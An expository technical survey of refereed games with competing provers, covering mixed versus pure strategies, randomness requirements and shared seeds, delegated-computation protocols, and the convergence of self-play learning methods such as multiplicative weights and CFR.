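Suppose the provers may now use mixed strategies. The second prover can still read the first one's plan, but the plan contains only probabilities, so the protocol fails on a no-instance. If the dishonest first prover picks each answer uniformly from three possibilities, the second prover can predict the answer to the referee's question with probability at most 1/3. The referee therefore finds a misreport at least 2/3 of the time, and wrongly accepts each time it does.

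No other protocol for the small version can do much better, because Kiwi and colleagues prove that with randomized provers the class falls from NP to P, the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without any prover. Their proof uses linear programming to calculate the value of the game.

Let ρ(r) be the probability of the referee's coin string r, and let q₀(r) and q₁(r) be the questions it leads to. Let V(r, a₀, a₁) be 1 if the referee accepts the answers a₀ and a₁, and 0 if it rejects them. Write x(q₀, a₀) for the probability that the first prover answers question q₀ with a₀, and y(q₁, a₁) for the corresponding probability for the second prover. Since each prover answers only one question, nothing else about their strategies matters. The referee accepts with probability

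sum over r, a₀, a₁ of ρ(r) · V(r, a₀, a₁) · x(q₀(r), a₀) · y(q₁(r), a₁).

Now fix the first prover's probabilities x. If the second prover always answers question q₁ with a₁, this contributes

c(q₁, a₁) = sum over all r with q₁(r) = q₁, and over all a₀, of ρ(r) · V(r, a₀, a₁) · x(q₀(r), a₀)

to the probability of acceptance. The second prover's best response is to choose, for each question, the answer with the smallest contribution. The first prover's guarantee is therefore the sum over q₁ of the smallest c(q₁, a₁).

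The first prover has to maximize a sum of minimums, which is not yet a linear program. Duality turns it into one by introducing a number u(q₁) for each question, which may not exceed any of the contributions c(q₁, a₁):

- Maximize the sum of all the u(q₁).
- Keep u(q₁) ≤ c(q₁, a₁) for every question q₁ and every answer a₁.
- For each question q₀, keep the numbers x(q₀, a₀) nonnegative and make them add up to 1.

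At the optimum, each u(q₁) equals the smallest contribution, so their sum equals the guarantee. Every c(q₁, a₁) is linear in x, so the problem is a single linear program. In the small version, it has polynomially many unknowns and constraints, so the referee can solve it in polynomial time without the provers.

Matching pennies is the smallest example. Suppose the referee accepts if the pennies match, and the first prover shows heads with probability x. The program then maximizes u subject to u ≤ x and u ≤ 1 − x, which gives u = 1/2. If x must be 0 or 1, the best u is 0. In general, making the provers deterministic adds only the restriction that every x(q₀, a₀) be 0 or 1, and that alone makes the problem NP-hard.

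Randomizing also means that the second prover gains no advantage from knowing the first prover's optimal mixed strategy in advance. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game would be the same if the second prover had not seen that strategy, or if the provers announced their strategies in the opposite order.

The linear program for the large version is exponentially big, so the class is in EXP. Since the order of commitment no longer matters, this version is also an ordinary one-round refereed game, and Feige and Kilian's theorem lowers the upper bound to PSPACE.

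| Type of game | Fixed strategies | Randomized strategies |
|---|---|---|
| two cooperating provers, one round | NEXP | NEXP |
| one message from each competing prover, no questions | S₂P | the same class |
| second prover knows the first one's strategy, small version | NP | P |
| second prover knows the first one's strategy, large version | NEXP | PSPACE |

Cooperating provers gain nothing from randomizing because they have no opponent to surprise. The class in the second row, S₂P, contains the questions for which the honest side always has a single string that works against every opposing string. The reference entry *RG(1)* describes the game with random messages as a randomized version of this class, and the two decide the same questions, as the previous section reported. The drops in the last two rows are real only if P is smaller than NP and PSPACE is smaller than NEXP, which most complexity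 theorists believe but no one has proved.

Letting the provers randomize weakens the referee in the last two rows, but the certificate game works only if they can randomize, because the honest prover there has a choice to hide. In the game of Kiwi and colleagues, the honest second prover needs to read a dishonest first prover's plan, and mixing lets the dishonest prover hide it. Randomizing helps whichever prover has something to hide, and the referee cannot allow it for the honest prover alone without knowing which one is honest.

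### Fixed answers to random questions

On a yes-instance of the protocol with fixed strategies, the honest first prover wins even though its opponent knows how it would answer any question, because the opponent does not know which question the first prover received. A protocol can therefore rely on unpredictable questions to protect a prover whose strategy is predictable.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, designed such a protocol for a customer who wants to hand a computation to two competing cloud services, at least one of which is reliable. The computation is a circuit with s wires and d layers of gates. The services are the provers, and one claims that the circuit outputs 1 while the other claims that it outputs 0. The protocol builds on Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol for PSPACE and on an earlier method for checking a single cloud service.

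The protocol encodes the gate values in each layer as values of a polynomial over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. For instance, over a field with 101 elements, 2t + 3 and 5t + 3 agree only at t = 0. If a prover sends the wrong one, a check at a random t exposes the error with probability 100/101, provided the prover doesn't know t when it answers.

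Let Ṽᵢ be the polynomial for layer i, with layer 0 as the output and layer d as the input. Each value of Ṽᵢ is a sum over pairs of gates in the next layer:

Ṽᵢ(z) = sum over w₀, w₁ of βᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₁).

The coefficients βᵢ depend on the circuit but not on its input. The referee asks the provers about partial sums, in which some of the variables have fixed values, instead of adding up all the terms. It sends one prover a set of curves and the other a set of points and lines that cross those curves at places only the referee knows. Each prover must return the relevant polynomials restricted to what it received.

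The referee checks the replies from the input layer upwards. It computes one value of the encoded input by itself and uses it to check the first polynomial at a hidden point. If the values match, it accepts that polynomial and uses it to compute the correct value of the next one at another hidden point. Many of these steps compare a polynomial from one prover with one from the other, and the referee identifies the lying prover from the first mismatch.

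Kol and Raz prove that each hidden point is uniformly distributed even given everything received by the prover it is hidden from. With their choice of field, a false polynomial passes its check with probability at most about 1/(2 log₂ s). This risk doesn't add up over the checks, because the lying prover is caught unless the first false polynomial passes. They bound the total error by 1/log₂ s, which is 1/20 for a circuit with about a million wires.

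For a given circuit, input and question, the only correct reply is the restriction of the true polynomial, so the honest prover's strategy is a fixed function of its question. Kol and Raz's definition allows the honest prover to toss coins, but in this protocol all the randomness comes from the referee's coins. A dishonest prover with a copy of the honest prover's program would learn only the true values, which it can compute anyway. It would gain a great deal from seeing the other prover's questions, which would help it locate the hidden points, so the protocol depends on keeping that information hidden.

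For a circuit of size s and depth d, the number of bits exchanged grows like d times a power of log s. A question in PSPACE corresponds to a circuit of exponential size but polynomial depth, so the messages stay polynomially long. Circuits for EXP also have exponential depth, so one round no longer suffices. With r rounds, Kol and Raz reduce the factor d to its r-th root, and about log d/log log s rounds make it negligible.

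Feige and Kilian's own protocol for EXP also uses many rounds. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, it rests on arithmetization, which replaces logical statements with polynomials. A request for the value of a polynomial has only one correct reply, so the honest prover can probably use a fixed strategy there too. This isn't certain, because a protocol with many rounds may also contain moves that the honest prover must keep its opponent from predicting. The equality with EXP doesn't settle the question either, because it applies to games in which both provers may use mixed strategies.

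A more recent protocol applies the same idea to machine learning. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a learner who must choose the more accurate of two models that it can only query, when checking a prediction against reality requires an expensive experiment. In the basic setting, where an answer is either right or wrong, a learner with two competing provers needs to check the true answer at only one point to pick, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With only one prover, it would have to check almost every point.

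The protocol's main tool lets the learner find the sum of a function t over all strings of d bits without looking up all 2ᵈ values. Suppose d = 2 and the values at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the sum is 10. A lying prover claims 12 and must split this between the two halves of the list. It says 4 and 8. The honest prover points to the second half, where the true sum is 6. The liar must then split 8 between the strings 10 and 11, and says 4 and 4. The honest prover points to 11, and the learner looks up t(11), finds 2 and rejects the claim. A false total forces a false claim about at least one half, so after d steps the liar has made a false claim about a single value.

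The honest prover wins this exchange with certainty, so a fixed strategy is enough by the averaging argument of the previous section. The honest prover sometimes has a choice, such as when the liar misstates both halves, but it can always point to the first.

The learner also needs random examples on which the two models disagree, and a dishonest prover allowed to choose them could favor its own model. The learner therefore draws a random number p between 0 and 1, and the provers must name the string at which the running total of the probabilities first passes p. If the probabilities were the four values above divided by 10, p = 0.35 would select 01, because the running total is 0.3 after 00 and 0.4 after 01. The learner checks both totals with the summing protocol. As in Kol and Raz's protocol, the learner's randomness determines the honest prover's reply, although the formal definition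 would let the honest prover randomize too.

Canetti and colleagues assume that one prover follows the protocol. They add that the guarantees of such protocols often seem to hold when both provers act strategically, and that one protocol for delegated computation is in commercial use with strategic provers. They also show that, for general models, the honest prover may still need exponential time to carry out a fixed strategy.

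### The cost of computing a strategy

A pure strategy may be preferable even when a mixed one has a better guarantee. Li and colleagues point out that pure strategies are easier to interpret and verify, and that they require no random bits. In games with perfect recall, however, a pure strategy is often harder to find than a mixed one, even though there are only finitely many pure strategies.

In 1992 Koller and Megiddo showed how to compute an optimal randomized strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the players have perfect recall. The tree of a refereed game is exponentially large, so their algorithm decides any such game in exponential time. This gives the upper bound in the EXP results above.

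For pure strategies, the difficulty depends on whether the game contains chance moves, such as the referee's coin tosses. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, prove that without chance moves, one can find the best pure strategy of a player with perfect recall in time proportional to the size of the tree. Against a fixed strategy in such a game, the opponent can foresee the entire course of play and gains nothing by observing it. One may therefore pretend that the opponent sees everything and work backwards from the end:

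- Where the opponent moves, take the smallest value among the moves.
- Where the player moves, find each move's worst value over all the positions that the player cannot tell apart, and take the move for which this worst value is largest.

In the certificate game, each certificate fails in the position where the no-prover has blocked it, so the procedure immediately returns 0. This is correct because a pure strategy guarantees only 0.

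Chance moves invalidate the shortcut because what the opponent observes may reveal the outcome of a chance move. Hansen and colleagues cite a proof by Blair and others that finding the best pure strategy is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even in zero-sum games with perfect recall. The proof encodes the problem of dividing a set of numbers into groups with equal sums.

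A small game shows how such a problem can arise. The referee draws one of several objects, with probability proportional to its weight, and shows it to the yes-prover, who puts it in box A or box B. The no-prover sees none of this and names a box. The yes-prover wins if the object is in the other one. A pure strategy assigns each object to a box in advance, and its guaranteed probability of winning is the lighter box's share of the total weight. With weights 4, 3 and 3, the best division is 4 against 6, which guarantees 0.4. With weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, an even division exists and guarantees 1/2. Deciding whether a pure strategy can guarantee 1/2 therefore means deciding whether the weights divide evenly, which is NP-hard in general. A yes-prover who tosses a fair coin for each object guarantees 1/2 whatever the weights are.

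Without perfect recall, the best pure strategy can instead be easier to compute than the best randomized one. Hansen and colleagues describe a game for one player who must call left or right three times but can never remember whether it has already called. The player loses 2 points for three lefts, 1 point for three rights, and nothing for any other sequence. A pure strategy repeats the same call, so it loses at least 1 point. If the player calls left with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, each time, its expected loss is only about 0.34. Finding the best pure strategy in one-player games of this kind takes linear time, while computing the best result a player can get by randomizing each move is NP-hard.

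These results limit how easily one can tell whether the honest prover in a particular game needs to randomize. A natural test compares the best guarantee of a pure strategy with the value of the game. With perfect recall, the value can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The best pure guarantee can be computed in linear time if the referee tosses no coins, but computing it is NP-hard when the referee may toss coins, as in protocols that use them to make the questions unpredictable.

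## Proofs about how much randomness is needed and where it must be kept

A prover that chooses evenly among eight certificates needs three random bits. In a larger game, the optimal mixed strategy may involve too many pure strategies to write down. But if a slightly weaker guarantee is enough, the prover can choose evenly from a much shorter list, which takes few random bits.

### A short list instead of a huge mixture

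Let v be the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game, N the number of the opponent's pure strategies, and ε the loss the prover will accept. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 1994) proves that if k is larger than ln N / (2ε²), there is a list of k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, such that choosing uniformly from the list guarantees the prover a winning probability above v − ε. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

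The proof picks the list at random. Take an optimal mixed strategy and draw k pure strategies s₁, ..., sₖ from it independently. Now fix one pure strategy τ for the opponent. The winning probabilities w(s₁, τ), ..., w(sₖ, τ) are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at least v. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such numbers is likely to fall below its expected value:

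Pr[the average of the w(sᵢ, τ) is at most v − ε] ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The chance that the list does this badly against at least one of the N opposing strategies is at most the sum of the N separate chances, N · e^(−2kε²). This sum is below 1 exactly when k > ln N / (2ε²). For such k, some list does not do this badly against any opposing strategy, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find one before play.

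If the opponent sends a single 100-bit message, N is 2¹⁰⁰ and ln N is about 69.31. For ε = 0.1, the list needs 69.31/0.02 strategies, or 3,466 after rounding up. Twelve random bits can pick from up to 4,096 strategies, so they are enough.

| Length of the opponent's message | Accepted loss ε | Strategies on the list | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.1 | 3,466 | 12 |
| 100 bits | 0.01 | 346,574 | 19 |
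| 1,000 bits | 0.1 | 34,658 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 0.1 | 34,657,360 | 26 |

Good lists are also common. In the first case, if the prover draws 4,096 strategies from its optimal mixture, the chance of getting a bad list is at most about 1 in 300,000.

Many games need far fewer strategies than this. In the certificate game, an even choice among ten certificates already limits the risk of losing to 1/10. But *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness* (Kalyanaraman and Umans, 2007) points out that the list cannot in general be shorter than about log N. For example, suppose a prover names one of 100 items while its opponent names any 50 of them, and the prover wins if its item is not among the 50. The opponent has about 2⁹⁶ pure strategies. A prover who chooses evenly among all 100 items wins half the time, but one who uses only 50 of them always loses to an opponent who names those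 50. To come within 0.1 of the value, the prover must use at least 84 items.

Newman (1991), in *Private vs. Common Random Bits in Communication Complexity*, had already used the same kind of argument for two cooperating parties who each hold part of an input and exchange messages to compute something about the whole. A protocol with shared coins is a probability distribution over deterministic protocols, and it must work for every input, just as a mixed strategy must work against every opponent. Newman samples a small collection of the deterministic protocols, which reduces the number of coins to the order of log n + log(1/(εδ)), where n is the length of the input, ε is the original error and δ is the fraction by which the error may grow. With so few coins, the parties no longer need a shared source, because one of them can toss the coins and tell the other the results, which a prover could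 not do safely with an opponent listening.

### Games with many rounds

In a game with many rounds, the opponent's pure strategy is a plan for every situation it can tell apart, so N is far larger. Suppose that in each of ten rounds the referee sends the opponent a 10-bit question and gets a 10-bit answer. The plan fixes the opponent's answers, so only the questions distinguish situations. There are 2¹⁰ situations in the first round, 2²⁰ in the second, and slightly more than 2¹⁰⁰ over all ten rounds, and the plan must give a 10-bit answer for each.

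For ε = 0.1, the list in the theorem now has about 4.4 × 10³² strategies, but picking one takes only 109 random bits. In general, the number of random bits grows roughly like the total length of the questions the opponent receives, plus a few logarithmic terms, so it is polynomial in every refereed game. Each strategy on the list may be exponentially long, but the prover never has to write it out. It uses the random bits to choose a strategy and then works out each move when it is due.

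Feigenbaum and colleagues used Newman's result in their study of many-round games. Lipton and Young add that their own theorem can be used to show that games with forgetful players correspond to NEXP and coNEXP. An exponentially long list of exponentially long strategies still fits in an exponentially long certificate, while an arbitrary mixed strategy might not.

The number of random bits has to grow with how much the opponent learns. Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies 100 times and see both pennies after each round. Even runs a deterministic program that Odd knows, started from a 12-bit seed that Odd does not know. Before each round, Odd finds all the seeds consistent with Even's play so far, predicts the side that most of them would show next, and shows the other side. Each win for Even rules out at least half of the remaining seeds. There are 4,096 possible seeds, so after 12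 wins only one is left, and Odd can predict the rest of Even's play. Even therefore wins at most 12 of the 100 rounds, compared with an average of 50 if Even tossed a fresh coin each round.

For a game with n strategies repeated T times, a method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire uses on the order of T · log n random bits in the worst case. Kalyanaraman and Umans reduce this to the order of log n + log log T + log(1/ε), and the player still does almost as well as the best single mixed strategy would have done. The matching-pennies argument implies that so few random bits can be enough only if the opponent does not see the moves the player draws.

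### Exactly optimal play

A prover also never needs to mix over more pure strategies than the size of the game tree. Koller and Megiddo (1996), in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*, proved that any mixed strategy can be replaced by one within that limit that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

A mixed strategy gives each end point of the game a weight, which is the probability that the player draws a pure strategy containing all of its own moves on the way there. These weights determine how the mixed strategy performs against any opponent. With L end points, they form a point in L-dimensional space, and mixing pure strategies averages their points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in L dimensions is also an average of at most L + 1 of them, so the player never needs to mix more than L + 1 pure strategies.

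For example, suppose the referee asks a prover one of ten yes-or-no questions, and the prover wants to answer yes half the time whichever question it gets. If it tosses a separate coin for each question in advance, it is choosing among 1,024 plans. It could instead toss one coin to choose between two plans, "yes to everything" and "no to everything". Because the referee asks only one question, nobody can tell the two methods apart.

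In a refereed game, this bound reduces the number of plans from doubly exponential to exponential. It holds even for a forgetful player, although finding the shorter mixture from the weights alone is then NP-hard. Kalyanaraman and Umans give a better bound for cases where the opponent has only a few pure strategies, showing that a player facing k of them needs at most k of its own. Both results allow unequal probabilities, so the number of plans doesn't determine the number of coin tosses. For instance, no fixed number of fair tosses gives a probability of exactly 1/3.

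### Letting the referee make the draw

If each prover sends one message and receives no questions, a pure strategy is a string. The honest prover can then send the referee its whole list and let the referee draw from it. The opponent cannot react to the draw as long as it takes place after both provers have sent their messages. The honest prover can therefore send the same message every time and still guarantee more than v − ε.

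*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) uses a version in which even the referee needs no coins. Each prover sends a list of strings, and the referee tries every string on one list against every string on the other, accepting if the yes-prover wins more than half of the pairings. Suppose the value to the yes-prover is at least 2/3 on a yes-instance and at most 1/3 on a no-instance, and take ε = 0.1. On a yes-instance, the honest list wins more than 56% of the pairings against any single string, and so also against any list. On a no-instance, the honest no-prover keeps the yes-prover's share below 44%, so the honest prover wins in both cases. With 100-bit messages, each list takes up about 43 kilobytes, and the referee checks about 12 million pairings.

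In the certificate game, three different certificates are enough. A blocking string can stop only one of them, so the yes-prover wins at least two thirds of the pairings. This generalizes the earlier repair, in which the yes-prover sent two certificates, and explains why one-message games decide the same questions with fixed strings as with random ones. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* traces this equivalence to the theorem of Althöfer and of Lipton and Young.

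Fortnow and colleagues use the lists to find out how hard it is to calculate the value of a "succinct" game. The table of payoffs in such a game may be exponentially large, but a small circuit computes any entry on request, as a referee's checking procedure does. They prove three things about these games:

- Calculating the value exactly is as hard as any question in EXP.
- Approximating it to within a fixed amount, such as 0.1, is complete for the "promise" version of S₂P, the class that one-message games decide. The problem belongs to that class and is as hard as anything in it. "Promise" means that the answer doesn't matter when the value is too close to the dividing line.
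- Approximating it to within a constant factor is harder than approximating it to within a fixed amount, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

Approximating the value within a constant factor requires distinguishing 0 from, say, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A short list can't make that distinction, because its error of ε is far larger than the difference.

They also give an algorithm that finds good lists for both players. It may toss coins and get instant answers to NP questions, and it runs in time polynomial in the circuit size and 1/ε. It repeatedly adjusts one player's mixture based on the other player's best replies. The mixture covers exponentially many strategies, but the algorithm stores only the list of replies so far and computes any probability it needs from that list. Removing the coin tosses would be difficult, because doing so would prove lower bounds on circuit size that theorists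 have been unable to prove by other means.

A prover who has to answer private questions can't hand over its strategies like this, because each one may be exponentially long.

### Drawing moves one at a time

A prover that keeps its own randomness can toss all its coins at the start or toss them as it goes. Kuhn's theorem says that with perfect recall it makes no difference to the result. von Stengel proves it by a direct conversion. For each situation, work out the probability that the mixed strategy plays all of the player's own earlier moves. Then choose move c with probability

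(probability of the earlier moves followed by c) / (probability of the earlier moves).

If the denominator is 0, the situation never arises and any choice will do.

Suppose a player calls heads or tails twice, using the plan heads-heads with probability 1/2, heads-tails with probability 1/4 and tails-tails with probability 1/4. The player can produce the same probabilities by drawing the calls one at a time. It first calls heads with probability 3/4. After heads, it calls heads again with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. After tails, it always calls tails.

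The conversion relies on the player's memory. With perfect recall, a player in a given situation has always made the same earlier moves, so the denominator is well defined. A player that has forgotten whether it first called heads or tails must use the same probabilities in both cases.

The two methods can still differ in how easily secrets leak. A prover that draws its whole strategy at the start must keep it secret until the game ends. If the prover instead tosses a new coin for each move, an opponent who reads its memory halfway through learns nothing about the tosses still to come.

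### Two copies that share no memory

Suppose the referee questions two copies of the yes-prover that can't communicate with each other, much as a judge might cross-examine two copies of an AI debater. As before, there are 8 valid certificates. The referee asks each copy for a certificate and accepts if both name the same valid one and the no-prover has not blocked it.

If both copies read the same secret 3-bit seed, they can use it to pick the same certificate. They then play exactly as a single prover would, and the best possible guarantee is again 7/8.

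Now suppose the copies draw independently. The first names certificate c with probability p(c), and the second names it with probability q(c). They agree on c with probability p(c)q(c), and the no-prover's best response is to block the certificate for which this product is largest. The guarantee is therefore

sum over c of p(c)q(c) − max over c of p(c)q(c).

The guarantee can never exceed 1/4. Let y(c) be the square root of p(c)q(c), and let M be the largest of these numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the y(c) add up to at most 1, so those for the unblocked certificates add up to at most 1 − M. The guarantee is the sum of the squares of those unblocked y(c). Since each is at most M, that sum is at most M(1 − M), which is never more than 1/4.

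The copies reach 1/4 by each tossing a separate fair coin to choose between the same two certificates. More certificates would make the choice harder for the no-prover to guess, but would also make the copies less likely to agree.

| Certificates used, with equal probability | Guarantee with a shared secret seed | Guarantee with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
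| 4 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 8 | 7/8 | 7/64 |

If the draws were independent, a well-prepared no-prover would make the referee wrongly reject a yes-instance at least three quarters of the time. The shared seed raises the yes-prover's chance of winning back above the 2/3 threshold.

Game theorists study such copies as a team of players with the same goal. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses the term "ex ante coordination" for teammates who can communicate only before the game, which is what a shared seed allows. As *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) explains, a team that can correlate its choices counts as one player in an ordinary two-player game. The minimax theorem then applies, but it fails when the copies draw independently. In that case, they can guarantee only 1/4 if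 they must announce their probabilities first, but can always get at least 7/8 if the no-prover must announce first.

According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), two teammates with m actions each can always secure at least 1/m of the correlated value by drawing independently, and in some games they can secure no more. With the 8 certificates, this guarantee is 7/64, which is what independent uniform draws achieve.

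A shared seed can't replace communication during the game. If one copy sees the block before answering and can tell the other, they can agree on an unblocked certificate and always win. If they share only a seed agreed beforehand, the other copy doesn't know to change its answer, and the guarantee remains 7/8. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) likewise distinguishes a device that correlates teammates' plans from one that lets them report what they have seen.

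### The secret seed

A deterministic program that takes a random seed as an extra input is a mixed strategy, because each value of the seed gives one pure strategy. A 12-bit seed can therefore replace a list of 4,096 strategies. The honest prover needs no randomness inside its program and can publish the program without lowering its guarantee.

The yes-prover can't publish its seed, because it could then guarantee no more than its best pure strategy does, which is 0 in the certificate game. The same is true in the game with two copies, where both copies need the seed but the no-prover must not learn it.

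If part of the seed leaks, only the part that is still secret is useful. With a 3-bit seed that selects one of the 8 certificates, the guarantee is 7/8 while the whole seed is secret. It falls to 3/4 if the no-prover learns one bit, to 1/2 if it learns two, and to 0 if it learns all three. The earlier formula, 1 − 2^(−H), still gives the guarantee if H is the min-entropy of the choice given everything the opponent knows.

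The seed must be unpredictable as well as secret. A program that computes its seed from the input x gains nothing, because both provers see x. If the program uses the clock time and the no-prover can narrow this down to four equally likely values, the no-prover can win at least a quarter of the time. Stretching a short seed into a long string of random-looking bits can work against an opponent that lacks the computing power to tell those bits from truly random ones, but it doesn't help against a prover with unlimited computing power, which can try every seed.

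The seed also has to be new for each game. If the yes-prover uses the same certificate in ten games and the referee publishes the strings after each one, the no-prover can block it in the last nine. With a new seed each time, the yes-prover can safely reveal each game's seed as soon as the no-prover has committed to its block in that game.

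## Self-play training: convergence theorems and measured exploitability

A prover that knows its optimal mixed strategy can carry it out with a secret seed, but a trained player has to find that strategy first, usually through self-play. Rewarding a player for winning doesn't necessarily teach it to mix.

In the certificate game, if the no-prover blocks each of the eight certificates equally often, the yes-prover wins just as often by always sending the third certificate as by mixing. If training lets the yes-prover drift toward the third certificate, the no-prover learns to block it, the yes-prover switches to another, and this cycle can continue forever.

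Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that simple self-play can end in a policy that is as exploitable as possible. A policy here is a behavior strategy, usually computed by a neural network. Some learning methods cannot produce mixed strategies because they estimate the value of each action and always take the one with the highest estimate.

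### Multiplicative weights on matching pennies

The multiplicative-weights update is the standard mathematical model of learning by repeated play. After each round, a player changes the probability of each action i by the rule

new probability of i ∝ old probability of i × e^(η·u(i)).

Here u(i) is the expected payoff of action i against the opponent's current policy, η is the step size, and ∝ means the player rescales the results to add up to 1. Policy-gradient methods, which train most of the neural networks discussed below, also make an action more likely when it has done better than the alternatives.

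Let Even and Odd play matching pennies with η = 1. Even starts by showing heads with probability 3/4 and Odd with probability 1/2. Odd would win 3/4 of the time with tails and 1/4 with heads, so its chance of showing heads drops to 1/(1 + e^0.5), about 0.38. Even would win half the time with either side, so its probabilities don't change. In the next round Odd favors tails, so Even's chance of showing heads falls to 0.70. Odd still faces mostly heads, so it moves further toward tails.

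| Updates made | Even's chance of heads | Odd's chance of heads | Divergence from equilibrium | Even's average over the rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.14 | – |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 17 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.23 | 0.50 |

After 17 updates, the players' strategies have circled the equilibrium once and ended up farther from it. Even's exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.50. But Even's average strategy over the 17 rounds is 0.502, which is almost unexploitable.

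The fourth column uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = sum over i of p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i)).

The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and grows without limit as q's probability for an action that p uses approaches 0. The table shows the sum of the two players' divergences, where p is the equilibrium strategy and q is the current policy.

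### What the theorems guarantee

The averages come with a guarantee. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total the player actually earned. Call the two players' regrets R₁ and R₂, their average strategies x̄ and ȳ, and the first player's average payoff m. By the definition of regret, the first player's best reply to ȳ earns at most m + R₁/T. That best reply earns at least the value v, so m is at least v − R₁/T. In the same way, no reply to x̄ can hold the first player below m − R₂/T. Therefore

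guarantee of x̄ ≥ v − (R₁ + R₂)/T.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the exploitability of the average strategy goes to 0. Freund and Schapire proved in the 1990s that multiplicative weights achieves this, with regret per round on the order of √(ln n / T) for n actions. In a standard form of the bound, if both players have n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, start from uniform mixtures and use a learning rate of η = √(8 ln n / T), the exploitability of each player's average strategy is at most √(2 ln n / T). For matching pennies, that is about 0.012 after 10,000 rounds.

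The current policies have no such guarantee. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights moves away from equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions. The main step of the argument is short. Let x* and y* be the equilibrium strategies and x and y the current policies. One update changes the first player's divergence by

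ln(sum over i of x(i) · e^(η·u(i))) − η · (payoff of x* against y).

The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so the first term is at least η times the payoff of x against y. In a fully mixed equilibrium, x* earns exactly v against every strategy. The first player's divergence therefore changes by at least η(xᵀAy − v), and the second player's by at least η(v − xᵀAy). These bounds add up to 0, and the inequality is strict unless the players are already at an equilibrium, so the total divergence rises at every step, however small η is. Play drifts toward the boundary, where players stop using some of their actions.

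With infinitely small steps, the total divergence stays constant instead. Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved, also in 2018, that play then cycles. From almost every starting point, it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Their theorem again assumes a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. It covers a family of methods called follow-the-regularized-leader, in which a player picks the mixture that maximizes its total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. Multiplicative weights is the member whose penalty is based on entropy. The penalty has a fixed size while past payoffs accumulate, so it can't keep the mixture close to even for long.

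In 2020 Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues extended the negative result to games with any number of players and any payoffs. They proved that under the continuous-time version of these methods, an equilibrium can be stable and attracting (play that starts nearby stays nearby and eventually reaches it) only if it is strict, meaning that each player has exactly one best response. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because a player who mixes must have at least two actions that do equally well.

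A learner's average policy can converge to a mixed equilibrium even if its latest policy never does. A developer who trains two provers through self-play and keeps only the final networks may therefore end up with policies that are not at equilibrium.

### Averaging and counterfactual regret minimization

The oldest remedy is to play the average policy from fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier policies, and the exploitability of the averages converges to zero.

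As Rudolph and colleagues explain, the correct way to average saved policies in a game with several moves is to pick one at random at the start and follow it to the end. The index of the chosen policy serves as the secret seed. Averaging the probabilities at each decision can produce different play. Suppose one saved policy always turns left, but would call tails if it were on the right, while another always turns right and calls heads. Averaging at each decision gives a player who calls tails half the time after turning right, although neither policy ever turns right and calls tails. A player who picks one policy at the start always calls heads after turning right.

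Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies regret minimization to each situation separately. For each action a, the player keeps a running total R(a) of how much more a would have earned than the current policy. It weights each entry by how likely the opponent and chance were to bring about that situation. It then chooses by the rule

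probability of a ∝ max(R(a), 0).

If heads has a total regret of 3 and tails a total regret of 1, the player shows heads with probability 3/4. Low regret in every situation implies low regret in the whole game, so the average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Two refinements are CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, and discounted CFR, which shrinks old totals so that early mistakes have less effect.

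CFR produced the first major successes in poker. Fan and Farina (2026) recount in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the program Cepheus used CFR+ to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. The solution is approximate, but a lifetime of play against it would not be enough to distinguish it statistically from an exact one. In no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount, Libratus combined CFR-style methods with search, DeepStack combined them with neural networks, and both defeated professionals. CFR is harder to apply to games such as Stratego, which are long and have an enormous number of hidden positions.

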